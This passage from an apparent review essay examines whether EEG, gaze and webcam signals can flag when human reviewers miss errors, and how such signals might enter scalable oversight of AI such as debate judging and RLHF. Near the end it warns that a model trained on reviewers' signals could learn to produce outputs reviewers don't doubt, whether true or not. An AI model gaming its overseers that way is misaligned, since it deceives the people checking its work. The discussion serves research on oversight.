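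These figures leave out the cost of the sensors and the loss of wrongly rejected work. They also depend on somebody having time to recheck a fifth of all outputs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, and 140 of 202 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents produced. Only 21 per cent said they relied on another developer to review it.

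### Why accuracy falls in use

The figures so far assume that the alarm performs as well at work as in its published test. That assumption often fails because of data leakage, where information about the test data gets into the training data. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues measured the effect in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024), using EEG from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 with memory complaints but no diagnosed impairment. They cut each recording into two-second segments and trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart.

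The network was right 99.8 per cent of the time when segments from the same person could appear in both training and test data. Its accuracy fell to 53.0 per cent, indistinguishable from guessing, on people left out of training. It had presumably learned to recognise individuals, each of whom had only one diagnosis.

This shortcut works less well when the label changes within a person, as it does for epileptic seizures. Brookshire and colleagues used a second network to identify seizures in recordings from 14 patients. Its accuracy fell from 79.1 to 65.1 per cent when they tested it on new people. Missed errors are probably somewhere between these two cases, because every reviewer misses some flaws but some miss many more than others. Brookshire and colleagues also examined 63 published studies that used similar methods to detect disorders, and only 17 clearly avoided this kind of leakage.

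Training and testing a classifier on the same person can overstate its accuracy even when recognising the person wouldn't help it. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, used EEG from 15 people watching film clips meant to produce different emotions. They cut each recording into one-second pieces and split the pieces randomly between training and testing. They also swapped the emotion labels on half the clips, which made the labels meaningless. In one comparison, the classifier scored 92.1 per cent with the swapped labels and 90.9 per cent with the true ones, apparently because it was recognising which clip each piece came from.

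The usual remedy is to keep each block of recording entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. This may be slightly too strict. In White and Power's experiment, random splitting overstated accuracy by up to 25 per cent, but splitting by block understated it by up to 11 per cent.

Workload detectors have the same problem. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, analysed EEG from 74 people doing memory tasks of varying difficulty. One classifier was right 85.2 per cent of the time when the data were split randomly into training and test sets. When it trained only on each person's first block of data and classified later blocks, as a newly installed monitor would, its accuracy fell to 65.9 per cent. It also lost most of its lead over simpler classifiers, so a team that relied on random splitting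 could have chosen the wrong classifier.

A missed-error alarm with sensitivity and specificity both at 85.2 per cent would find between five and six times as many missed errors as random rechecking. With both at 65.9 per cent, it would find about twice as many.

In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) used a webcam to record 72 people working at three levels of difficulty. Their classifiers identified the level 85 per cent of the time, but only 43 per cent of the time for people they had not been trained on. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

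An average across new people can also hide large differences between them. In *Synheart Capacity* (2026), a stress detector averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.70 across 21 people it had not trained on, but individual results ranged from 0.506 to 0.978. Such an alarm would work very well for one reviewer and barely better than random rechecking for another. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) reports a failure in live use, where the EEG workload reading never changed for five pilots, however difficult the flight was.

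*Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* (Roy, Hinss and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to build classifiers that identify three levels of workload. Fifteen people did a multitasking test on three days, each a week apart. Teams trained their classifiers on data from the first two days and had to identify the workload levels on the third. The winner was right 54 per cent of the time, and three of the ten valid entries did no better than chance. Some of these had done well when their designers trained them on one of the first two days and tested them on the other.

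When workload detection becomes less accurate from one session to the next, changes in how the sensors sit on the head may not be the main reason. *Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use* (Estepp and Christensen, 2015) found that refitting the electrodes between sessions did not itself make detection less accurate. People's brain activity also changes with sleep, caffeine, mood and practice, which fitting the sensors more carefully can't do much to correct.

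Plain accuracy is even more misleading here than in the fact-checking experiment. In the worked example, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.4 per cent accurate, while the useful alarm would be only 80 per cent accurate. Their balanced accuracies would be 50 and 75 per cent. This is why *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) advises against reporting accuracy alone when one class is much larger than the other.

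A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often missed errors actually occur, so that about 90 per cent of the approvals it scores at 90 per cent are missed errors. A detector trained on equal numbers of missed errors and sound outputs won't be calibrated at work, where missed errors are much rarer. In the training data, a score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 that an output is a missed error. The worked example has 165 sound approvals for every missed error, so the odds fall to 9 to 165, and the display should show a chance of about 5 per cent instead of 90.

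A designer can correct this with arithmetic if they know the base rate and the signals mean the same thing in both places. The second condition is harder to meet. *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) recorded 83 people doing a memory test, driving in a simulator or playing two video games. Combining all the signals distinguished easy from hard conditions with an AUC of up to 0.87, and eye tracking alone gave 0.83. Classifiers trained on several of these activities stayed calibrated on them, but when the researchers left an activity out of training, the classifier sometimes failed on it. A detector trained on code review might therefore fail on contract review.

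Sale and colleagues and Oppelt and colleagues both labeled their data by task difficulty, so their classifiers could learn to detect the movements that a hard task requires. In the webcam experiment, people's mouths opened more under high load, probably because the harder conditions required more responses to radio messages. They also looked down at the keyboard more. A classifier that relied on these movements could not detect high load in a reviewer who reads silently.

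Real work also varies in ways the labels leave out. Bagheri and Power (2022), in *Simultaneous Classification of Both Mental Workload and Stress Level*, point out that workload and stress often change together outside the laboratory, so a system designed around only one of them may be unreliable. Task difficulty would be an even worse substitute for missed errors, since people miss flaws in easy outputs too.

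### Comparing people with themselves

Fitting a detector to each person avoids some of these losses. Sale and colleagues' webcam classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time when they had two minutes of data from a new person at each level of difficulty. With more data, accuracy rose to 73 per cent and was still improving. In the caption experiment, personal gaze detectors also did better than general ones, but each needed about 136 labelled judgements.

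A detector trained on one person's data still has to be tested on days outside that data. In *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026), the best personal model identified mood with 90 per cent accuracy when training and test data could come from the same days, but accuracy was below 40 per cent when the researchers held out a whole day for testing.

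Labelled examples of missed errors would be especially slow to collect. An employer would need roughly 80 missed errors to measure an alarm's sensitivity for one reviewer to within about 10 percentage points. If the reviewer misses 60 per cent of errors, the employer would have to plant about 135. At the average times in the coding experiment, reviewing the flawed outputs alone would take more than 17 hours, and the employer might have to repeat the exercise when the reviewer's signals or work changed.

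Planting 135 flaws at a realistic rate of 1 per cent would also require 13,500 outputs. The employer could plant them more densely, but a reviewer who finds a flaw in every other output will start to expect them. The detector would then learn how wary reviewers look when they miss a flaw, which may not apply to a reviewer who has seen nothing wrong for a week.

A simpler option, which needs no labelled errors, is to compare reviewers with their own usual behaviour. Dissanayake and colleagues' data suggest this is worthwhile even for simple measures. Participants rated their checking as more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer than usual or had run the code more often. But people who generally gave themselves higher ratings did not generally spend longer or run more tests than others. A rating of 4 from someone who usually gives 5 may therefore be a better warning than a 3 from someone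 who always gives 3.

A personal baseline treats whatever someone usually does as normal, so the alarm would not go off for a reviewer who skims everything. The alarm could detect when a careful reviewer has a bad afternoon, but finding a reviewer who is always careless requires comparing them with other people or with a standard for the task.

### When most alarms are false

People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring the alarm is the right decision if a recheck costs more than the $8.30 it saves on average.

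But people may also give up on an alarm that is worth answering, because its benefits are hard to see. When 2.1 per cent of alarms are right, there is a 12 per cent chance that a run of 100 alarms contains no missed errors. The second reviewer finds only 40 per cent of the errors they see, so they have a 43 per cent chance of finding nothing in 100 flagged outputs. If they lose patience and check only every third alarm, they will see 14 of the missed errors instead of 42.

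An employer could spare the second reviewer the feeling of constant false alarms by mixing flagged outputs, unmarked, into their ordinary work. But only about 2 per cent of the flagged outputs would be flawed, compared with 1 per cent of the first reviewer's work. The second reviewer would be looking for rare flaws under much the same conditions that led the first to miss them.

The employer could also raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms. The table shows the effect on the alarm in the worked example, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

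| Specificity | Sensitivity | Alarms | Missed errors flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 2,022 | 42 | 2.1% |
| 95% | 39% | 518 | 23 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 17% | 109 | 10 | 9.3% |

At the strictest setting, the alarm would be worth answering even if each recheck cost $20. The second reviewer would recheck only 109 outputs, but 50 of the 60 missed errors would not trigger an alarm.

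## Does oversight improve when a system acts on the signals?

A system could respond to an overseer's signals by sending an output to a second reviewer, taking over some of the overseer's work, handing some back to keep them alert, or sounding an alarm. Fatigue alarms for drivers have the best evidence of benefit. The evidence is weaker for systems that use EEG to adjust how much an operator has to do. In the experiment that best isolated the effect of the brain signal, acting on it did not reliably improve performance.

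### From measurement to action

These systems run in a closed loop. A sensor measures the operator, and when the reading crosses a threshold, the system changes something, such as the task, the level of automation, or what stands out on the screen. Then it measures again and can reverse the change. When the loop changes how much of the work the machine does, engineers call it adaptive automation.

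The right change depends on the operator's state. An overloaded air traffic controller needs less to do, while a bored one may need more. Underload and overload can produce similar signals, so a misclassification could lead the system to give extra work to someone who is already struggling.

Di Nocera (2007), in *Cognitive Aspects and Behavioral Effects of Transitions Between Levels of Automation*, found that switching between levels of automation can itself make people perform worse, because they have to disengage from one way of working and take up another. Even a correct switch can therefore reduce performance. He also discusses a laboratory system that combined EEG, heart, eye and breathing signals and classified operators' states correctly 82 to 86 per cent of the time. He considers this a fairly good result but not enough to ensure safety. In a closed loop, every wrong classification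 can trigger a switch that the operator didn't need.

### Does the brain signal matter?

If operators perform better when EEG controls their automation than when they do everything by hand, the EEG may have timed the help well, or they may have benefited from having any help at all. A yoked control separates these explanations by pairing each participant whose EEG controls the automation with a partner who receives the same switches at the same times, regardless of the partner's own EEG. If the first participant's task becomes manual after three minutes and automatic again after five, so does the partner's. Both get the same amount of help, so a reliable difference between the groups would suggest that matching the help to a person's own brain activity matters.

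Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used this design in NASA-funded experiments with students, reported in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In the first experiment, participants kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, managed fuel tanks, and watched four gauges that an automatic system was supposed to correct. The system failed to correct 10 per cent of the deviations for some participants and 35 per cent for others. Participants had ten seconds to notice each failure and press a key.

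The EEG controlled only the joystick task. Every two seconds, a computer calculated an engagement index by dividing the strength of fast beta rhythms by the combined strength of alpha and theta rhythms, then compared it with the person's average from a practice session. The computer switched the task to manual when engagement was low, to draw the person back in, and to automatic when engagement was high.

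In a second experiment, participants could press a button to automate the joystick task for ten seconds at a time. They also had yoked partners, who received the same switches to automation but had no button. Each experiment's analysis included 36 participants.

| Group | Automation failures detected | Display values recalled | Workload rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own EEG switched the task | 87% | 68% | 58.6 |
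| Yoked partners | 77% | 61% | 63.3 |
| Pressed a button to switch | 89% | 64% | 73.5 |
| Yoked partners | 82% | 71% | 60.5 |

In the EEG experiment, the two groups did not differ reliably on the joystick task, the fuel tanks, failure detection or workload. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With about 18 people in each group, a simple two-group comparison would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation.

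Bailey and colleagues did find a possible benefit in situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is currently doing. After each 15-minute trial, the screen went blank and participants reported the values of five displays. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency recalled fewer values overall. This gap appeared among the yoked partners but was largely absent among participants whose own EEG controlled the switching.

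This is encouraging for oversight because complacent people are the most likely to stop checking, and the researchers had predicted that they would benefit most. But the evidence is thin. The interaction had a p-value of 0.015, and the design allowed about three dozen tests involving the EEG link, so one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance. In follow-up comparisons, complacency-prone yoked partners did worse than both groups of less complacent people. The researchers don't report a reliable difference between those partners and the complacency-prone people with the EEG link, which is the most important comparison.

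Earlier experiments with the same kind of system looked more successful, but Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons those experiments made. Freeman and colleagues compared a loop that steadied engagement with one that deliberately pushed it to extremes, so the second loop may have harmed performance. Prinzel and colleagues found that people tracked about 15 per cent better with the adaptive system than when they did all the tracking by hand. Neither comparison shows that a person's own EEG is a better trigger than somebody else's.

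The button experiment suggests that automatic switching might help simply because people don't have to decide when to use the automation. People who had to make that decision reported a much higher workload than their partners and managed the fuel tanks worse. Bailey and colleagues see the EEG group's lower workload as an advantage of the brain-based system, but both groups of yoked partners, whose own EEG controlled nothing, also reported a much lower workload than the people with the button. Most of the reduction therefore probably came from not having to decide, and a timer could remove that decision too.

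### Air traffic controllers

More realistic experiments with air traffic controllers have produced better-looking results, but they lacked a yoked control. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested a system that triggers automation when EEG signals indicate overload. The participants were 12 students finishing their air traffic control training in Toulouse. The system was calibrated for each student on three minutes each of easy and hard traffic. In checks on these calibration data, it distinguished easy from hard traffic about 75 per cent of the time.

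When the EEG reading was high, the system simplified the radar screen. It removed aircraft irrelevant to the student's sector, showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and made collision warnings easier to notice. Each student handled one 15-minute scenario with this system and one without it.

The system intervened more often during hard traffic than easy traffic, as intended. With the system on, students completed actions on the interface faster (p = 0.045). They also rated their workload lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). During hard traffic, the EEG workload index was lower with the system on.

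A cleaner screen may be faster to use no matter when it appears. The change in the EEG index is also ambiguous, because removing aircraft left the students with less to look at as well as less to do. The speed measure covered actions such as opening a menu and choosing a route, and did not show whether students caught more conflicts between aircraft. To show that the EEG was useful, the system would have to beat one that simplified the screen whenever traffic was heavy, which would need no EEG because the computer already tracks the number of aircraft.

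Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, built a system that responds to the opposite problem, an overseer with too little to do. Fourteen professional air traffic controllers supervised highly automated traffic at a simulated Munich airport and rarely had to step in, much like someone who reviews the output of a reliable AI.

Every five minutes, the system checked an EEG-based vigilance score. If the score had been mostly low, it gave the controllers back the tasks of accepting incoming aircraft and resolving conflicts. It also displayed questions about the traffic and highlighted aircraft they hadn't looked at for some time. The system returned to full automation when vigilance recovered.

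Over 45 minutes, controllers' average vigilance score fell by 49.9 per cent with fixed automation and by 21.4 per cent with the adaptive system. They spent 60 per cent of the time in the low-vigilance state without the adaptive system and 39 per cent with it.

This improvement is hard to interpret because of how the researchers trained the score. They recorded each controller for 15 minutes and labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance". During the first five minutes, they also asked the controller two questions about the traffic. A high score may therefore reflect answering questions or having just started a session, rather than vigilance. The adaptive system asked questions and gave people things to do, so it could have raised the score without making them better at noticing a failure.

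The eye-tracking results are more persuasive because they don't depend on the EEG labels. Controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner with the adaptive system, typically within about four or five seconds. The highlighting probably doesn't explain this, because the system highlighted an aircraft only after it had travelled 1.5 nautical miles unseen, which takes more than 20 seconds at 250 knots. More likely, controllers looked sooner because they sometimes had to accept new aircraft by hand.

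Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their system with one that changed the automation at random times. They also could not measure how well people performed, because full automation left controllers with almost nothing to do. The experiment suggests that giving supervisors some work keeps them more involved, but it does not show that an EEG cap is the best way to decide when to give it to them. An employer could try giving supervisors manual work for ten minutes in every half hour and see whether they caught more failures.

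A loop also can't adapt to someone whose reading never changes, as happened with five pilots in the virtual-reality flight trainer from 2025.

### Fatigue alarms on the road

Fatigue alarms have two advantages over these systems. Closed eyelids are a much more direct sign of trouble than a change in EEG rhythms, and the obvious remedy is to stop and rest, though drivers don't always do so.

In Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues' *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (2009), 102 truck drivers covered 2.4 million miles in trucks fitted with a camera that estimated how much of the time their eyes were closed. Some drivers received warnings and others served as a control group. The warned drivers had their eyes closed less of the time overall, but they did not have reliably fewer crashes, near-crashes and other conflicts, and they slept no more or better than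 before.

The alarm gave many false alerts, partly because it could register a look at the mirrors as closed eyes. When the system warned drivers that they were drowsy, they often made a phone call or rolled down a window instead of stopping. Sometimes they may have had no safe place to park. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the prototype improved safety overall, but the results support only the narrower claim that it reduced signs of drowsiness.

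Alarm fatigue can affect drivers too, according to the National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016). But most drivers in Blanco and colleagues' study said they kept relying on the device despite its false alarms, although they were reluctant to recommend it.

Newer systems seem to work better. *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), an article by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, describes a research programme that included a randomised trial with fleet drivers. Alarms from Guardian, a camera system that detects eyelid closure, reduced fatigue events by 55 per cent, hard braking by 48 per cent and hard cornering by 34 per cent. Optalert, which also monitors the eyes, reduced serious drowsiness events by more than half and harsh braking by a similar amount. Lane-departure warnings brought no improvement.

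The braking results are particularly useful because a driver who learned what sets off the alarm could reduce the number of recorded fatigue events, but wouldn't brake less sharply as a result. The trial did not show that the alarms prevented crashes, and NRMA's article gives neither the number of drivers nor the margins of error. It also doesn't say whether a buzzer at random times would have woken drivers too. The lack of that comparison matters less here than in the EEG experiments, because a driver whose eyes have closed at 100 kilometres an hour needs the alarm immediately.

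Drivers with Optalert also napped more often, although nobody had told them to manage their fatigue differently. Those with Guardian drank slightly more caffeine during their shifts, which postpones tiredness but doesn't relieve it as a nap does.

Results also depend on the product. The same programme tested a camera system built into Subaru cars, which detected only about 10 per cent of severe driving impairments and had a false alarm rate of 33 per cent.

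Employers can also respond when a sensor detects that a driver is drowsy. Silveira (2021) found that the Optalert sensor raised alertness among off-road truck operators in an open-pit mine when the mine combined it with set procedures for dealing with drowsy operators. Because the two were combined, it is hard to say how much the sensor contributed. Combining them is probably still the right approach, because a supervisor can authorise a break that a driver feels unable to take.

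### The crash in Tempe

Recording inattention can prevent an accident only if someone or something responds to it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The employee had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact.

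A camera inside the car recorded clear evidence of this, but Uber had no threshold for acting on it and took no action. Uber could have used such recordings to check whether its operators were watching the road, but the board found that it rarely did. The company had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

This was an easy case for detection because a person looking at a phone isn't watching the road. Nobody needed to infer the operator's trust, workload or state of mind. An alarm in the last few seconds might have come too late, but an alarm the first time the operator looked away for too long, or a manager's review of a recording from an earlier shift, would have had a much better chance of preventing the crash.

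But drivers can learn to satisfy an alarm without paying more attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, reported in 2024 on people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. They learned to respond quickly, before the reminders escalated, but over the weeks they also spent more time looking away or doing other things around the time of the reminders.

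Drivers can also game a camera that tracks their eyes, though it is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel. If the alarm goes off after three seconds of looking away from the road, a driver can look at a phone for two and a half, glance up and look down again. The system could instead add up the time spent looking away over the last minute, but drivers would still learn only where to point their eyes, and people can look at something without taking it in.

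### Assistants that respond to a reader's gaze

A system has more time to respond when someone is reviewing text than when they are driving, and the person's gaze can suggest which passage needs attention. In Danry, Hernandez and colleagues' *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), 36 people read short Wikipedia passages while wearing glasses with cameras that recorded the scene and their eye movements. Every half second, an AI model received an image with a red dot where the person was looking and recorded the word or object under it. The model then used the whole sequence to estimate which parts the person had found difficult.

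After the person finished reading, a voice assistant offered help with those parts. In the comparison condition, the same assistant guessed the difficult parts from the text alone. Everyone used both versions, each with a different passage. This is a demanding comparison because people received help in both conditions, and the only difference was whether the assistant used information about their gaze.

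People answered 96.3 per cent of recall questions correctly with the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9 per cent with the other one (p = 0.019). There were only three recall questions per passage, so the difference is eight correct answers across all 36 people. The gaze-aware assistant did not reliably improve their scores at defining terms, or on questions that tested deeper understanding, where they scored 51.9 per cent with it and 49.1 per cent with the other assistant.

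Readers rated the gaze-based guesses as more accurate and more personal. But the advantage in accuracy disappeared on difficult passages, perhaps because a model can predict from the text alone which parts will trouble most readers. Several people said the system mistook their rereading for confusion, and one said the parts it flagged as a struggle were the ones they understood best.

Danry and colleagues had first tried helping people while they read. In pilot sessions, the assistant often interrupted at bad moments and frustrated people even when it had correctly identified a difficulty, so they moved the help to the end. A reviewer could probably accept that delay because they can still reject a document after reading it.

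Better recall would help a reviewer compare an AI's summary with a source they had read earlier. But the experiment did not ask anyone to find errors, and a reader can remember the number of patients in a trial perfectly without noticing that the summary got it wrong. The questions on deeper understanding tested something closer to what a reviewer needs to spot a bad argument, and the assistant made no reliable difference to the answers.

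Acting on these signals could make checking worse. If a reviewer rereads a sentence because it seems wrong, an assistant that treats rereading as a sign of confusion would explain what the sentence means, and a fluent explanation might lead the reviewer to drop a justified doubt. Showing the reviewer the original evidence for the sentence would be safer, because that would help whether they were confused or suspicious.

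Researchers could test this by planting errors in the passages and counting how many of them readers catch. They could also use the yoked control, giving some readers help based on another person's gaze. If those readers caught as many errors as readers who got help based on their own gaze, there would be little reason to use eye tracking.

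## Where could these signals enter scalable oversight of AI?

In debate, one method of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. A developer could use signals from judges and other reviewers to decide when they need a break, choose which approvals go to a second reviewer, weight each judgement by the reviewer's state, or study in the laboratory why methods such as debate fail. Laboratory study is the most promising use, because experimenters know the right answers and can average over many trials. Using the signals to train AI is the riskiest, because a model could learn to produce outputs that reviewers don't doubt, whether or not they are true.

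### How people go wrong with AI help

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) tested what happens when people know that an AI is usually right. They asked 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants read GPT-4's answer to each question, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and said how likely each option was to be correct. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time.

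After their research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For instance, someone might confirm a harmless step in the AI's argument and take this as support for its conclusion.

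The questions may explain part of the effect. Ten other people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and got 73 per cent right, about the same as everyone else. On some questions, the easiest evidence to find may support the wrong answer. Comparing how confident people became in the same wrong answers, with and without the AI, would help to separate the two explanations.

Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4, but it did not improve their accuracy. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, half read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning a chatbot. The arguments made no reliable difference overall, but people who read them did better when the AI was wrong.

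In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success by choosing when to ask people. An AI fact-checker and online workers judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They left the 280 lowest-confidence sentences to people, whose majority verdict was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI.

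This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 89.3 per cent. Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when the workers could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. But when the display also included the AI's reasoning and verdict, workers did worse than unaided workers on sentences the AI had got wrong. Showing arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, avoided this problem but did not make people more accurate.

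### Breaks and second reviewers

The least demanding use of these signals is to time reviewers' breaks, because severe drowsiness is fairly easy to detect and an unnecessary break wastes only a few minutes. However, to justify the sensor, breaks timed this way would have to help reviewers catch more flaws than the same number of breaks at fixed times.

Rest also wouldn't remove confirmation bias. The freelancers spread their 48 questions over several weeks, and few spent more than 20 minutes on a question even when they had longer. Practice may help more. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, although weaker workers may have dropped out by then.

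Using these signals to choose which approvals get a second review is harder. A reviewer who has spent 20 minutes becoming surer of a wrong answer may have little doubt left for a sensor to detect. The signals would also have to add information beyond the AI's own confidence, which needs no sensor and has already been used to identify sentences that the fact-checker got wrong about 40 per cent of the time. A fair test would be to take outputs with similar AI confidence and check whether the reviewer's signals predict which ones the reviewer gets wrong.

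An eye tracker might show that a reviewer never read the evidence, which a developer couldn't learn from the AI's confidence. But when flaws are rare, most approvals flagged this way will still be correct.

### Weighting each judgement

Suppose three people judge an answer. One is rested and right 80 per cent of the time, while the other two are tired and each right 65 per cent. If they make mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 79 per cent of the time.

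The best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the person is right. That gives the rested judge ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and each tired judge ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. The rested judge therefore outvotes the other two together, so the group is right 80 per cent of the time. Knowing everyone's state perfectly improves accuracy by only about one percentage point over a simple vote. Adding two more tired judges and taking a simple vote would do slightly better, at 81 per cent.

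A real sensor would sometimes mistake a tired judge for the rested one. A system that followed whoever looked most rested would have to identify the rested judge correctly 91 per cent of the time to match the simple vote. If the same falsehood fools all three judges, no weighting of their votes will help.

A developer could instead weight judgements by confidence. In Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues' *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (2026), 30 people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images. For each pair, they picked the image they preferred and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

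The number of times a person's gaze switched between the images was the best predictor of confidence. In a cross-person test, it separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for response time and 55 per cent for always guessing "not high". Its advantage over response time was smaller on AUC (0.70 against 0.66). People also switched more often per second when they were unsure (0.38 times, against 0.31 when confidence was high), so the extra switching wasn't only a result of taking longer.

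Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving confident choices more weight in AI training, removing uncertain ones, or sending them for a second review. But keeping only the high-confidence choices in their experiment would have discarded more than half the data, probably including many of the closest comparisons. Confident people can also be wrong, as were the programmers who confidently missed bugs. The image experiment can't test whether confident choices are better, because a preference between two pictures has no correct answer. Participants could also report their confidence by pressing one key.

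### Studying why debate fails

In the laboratory, these signals can be useful even if they only show a difference between group averages. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone can stop a single output, from systemic oversight, where developers look at patterns over time and redesign the system. Laboratory results would inform systemic oversight.

Jain and colleagues suggest that workers may have ignored the two opposing AI arguments. Eye tracking could show whether they did. If they skipped one side, the display needs to change, but if they read both sides carefully and still couldn't tell which was right, the problem is in the arguments.

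Eye tracking could also help explain confirmation bias. A researcher who becomes surer of a wrong answer might never have opened a page that contradicts it, or might have read the contradiction and dismissed it. Recchia and colleagues' screen recordings show which pages participants opened. An eye tracker could also show whether they looked at the contradicting sentence.

One proposal is to model the judge in a debate using signal detection theory, a standard tool in cognitive science. Before choosing a winner, judges would rate the truth of each small claim in the debate and their confidence in that rating. Researchers could then calculate each judge's d′, a measure of how well the judge tells true claims from false ones.

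Suppose one judge accepts 80 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones, while another accepts 95 and 70 per cent. Both have a d′ of about 1.1, so they are about equally good at telling true claims from false ones. The second judge is much more willing to accept claims, and might improve after a warning about how many are false. A judge with a d′ near zero needs better evidence or more knowledge. Meta-d′, a related measure, captures how well judges' confidence separates their correct ratings from their mistakes.

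The proposal doesn't involve sensors, but they would fit it well. Each claim has a clear starting time and a known truth value, so researchers could compare a judge's gaze or EEG between the false and true claims the judge accepted. A drawback is that rating every claim probably makes judges read more carefully than they would in an ordinary debate.

### Gaze and EEG as training feedback

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Several research groups have tried adding eye or brain signals to this process.

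The best-known system is GazeReward, from *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025). It gives the reward model an estimate of how long a reader would look at each word. With one base model, this raised accuracy in predicting preferences from 65.9 to 70.2 per cent on one dataset and from 54.7 to 62.3 per cent on another.

However, GazeReward used synthetic gaze, which programs trained on older reading experiments predicted from the text alone, so it can't reveal whether a particular overseer was tired, doubtful or fooled. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It trained a model on people's eye movements over charts and pictures, then, as a control, shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the examples. Accuracy barely changed, at 55.8 per cent with shuffled gaze and 55.9 per cent with real gaze. The same test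 on GazeReward would show how much of its improvement comes from the predicted gaze.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the gaze of 24 people reading pairs of chatbot answers. Readers spent slightly longer per word on the answers that the original dataset marked as rejected, by 0.20 standard deviations overall and 0.26 where the annotators were unanimous. If these differences follow a bell curve, guessing that the faster-read answer was the preferred one would be right about 58 to 60 per cent of the time. Synthetic gaze from one of the programs behind GazeReward showed no significant difference on the unanimous answers.

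In the image experiment, by contrast, people looked longer at the option they preferred (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and returned to it more often (3.3 times against 2.9). The standardised effects are very large (0.99 and 1.77 standard deviations), but that reflects how consistently the differences appeared in each person's average over 60 trials. For single choices, gaze predicted the preferred image with 68 per cent accuracy in a cross-person test that excluded where people looked last. Since a long look suggests that someone prefers an image but dislikes a paragraph, a developer couldn't use the same reward for long looks with both.

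In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) decoded preferences from EEG. They trained a program to score positive sentences above neutral or negative ones, using existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The program was right 79.3 per cent of the time with the text alone, 82.9 per cent with EEG added, and 75.4 per cent with random noise in place of the EEG. The noise test makes it more likely that the EEG contributed something. But the program learned to recognise positive sentences, which is much easier than recognising true ones.

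Noisy signals can still be useful in training because their errors partly average out. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* explains that the EEG response to a perceived error is attractive because it arises automatically and doesn't interrupt the task. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), adding this response to the reward helped a program learn faster with nearly all of the 12 people's EEG decoders, even those that were only moderately accurate. A signal too noisy to use as an alarm could therefore still change what a model learns, for better or worse.

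### When a model learns to raise no doubt

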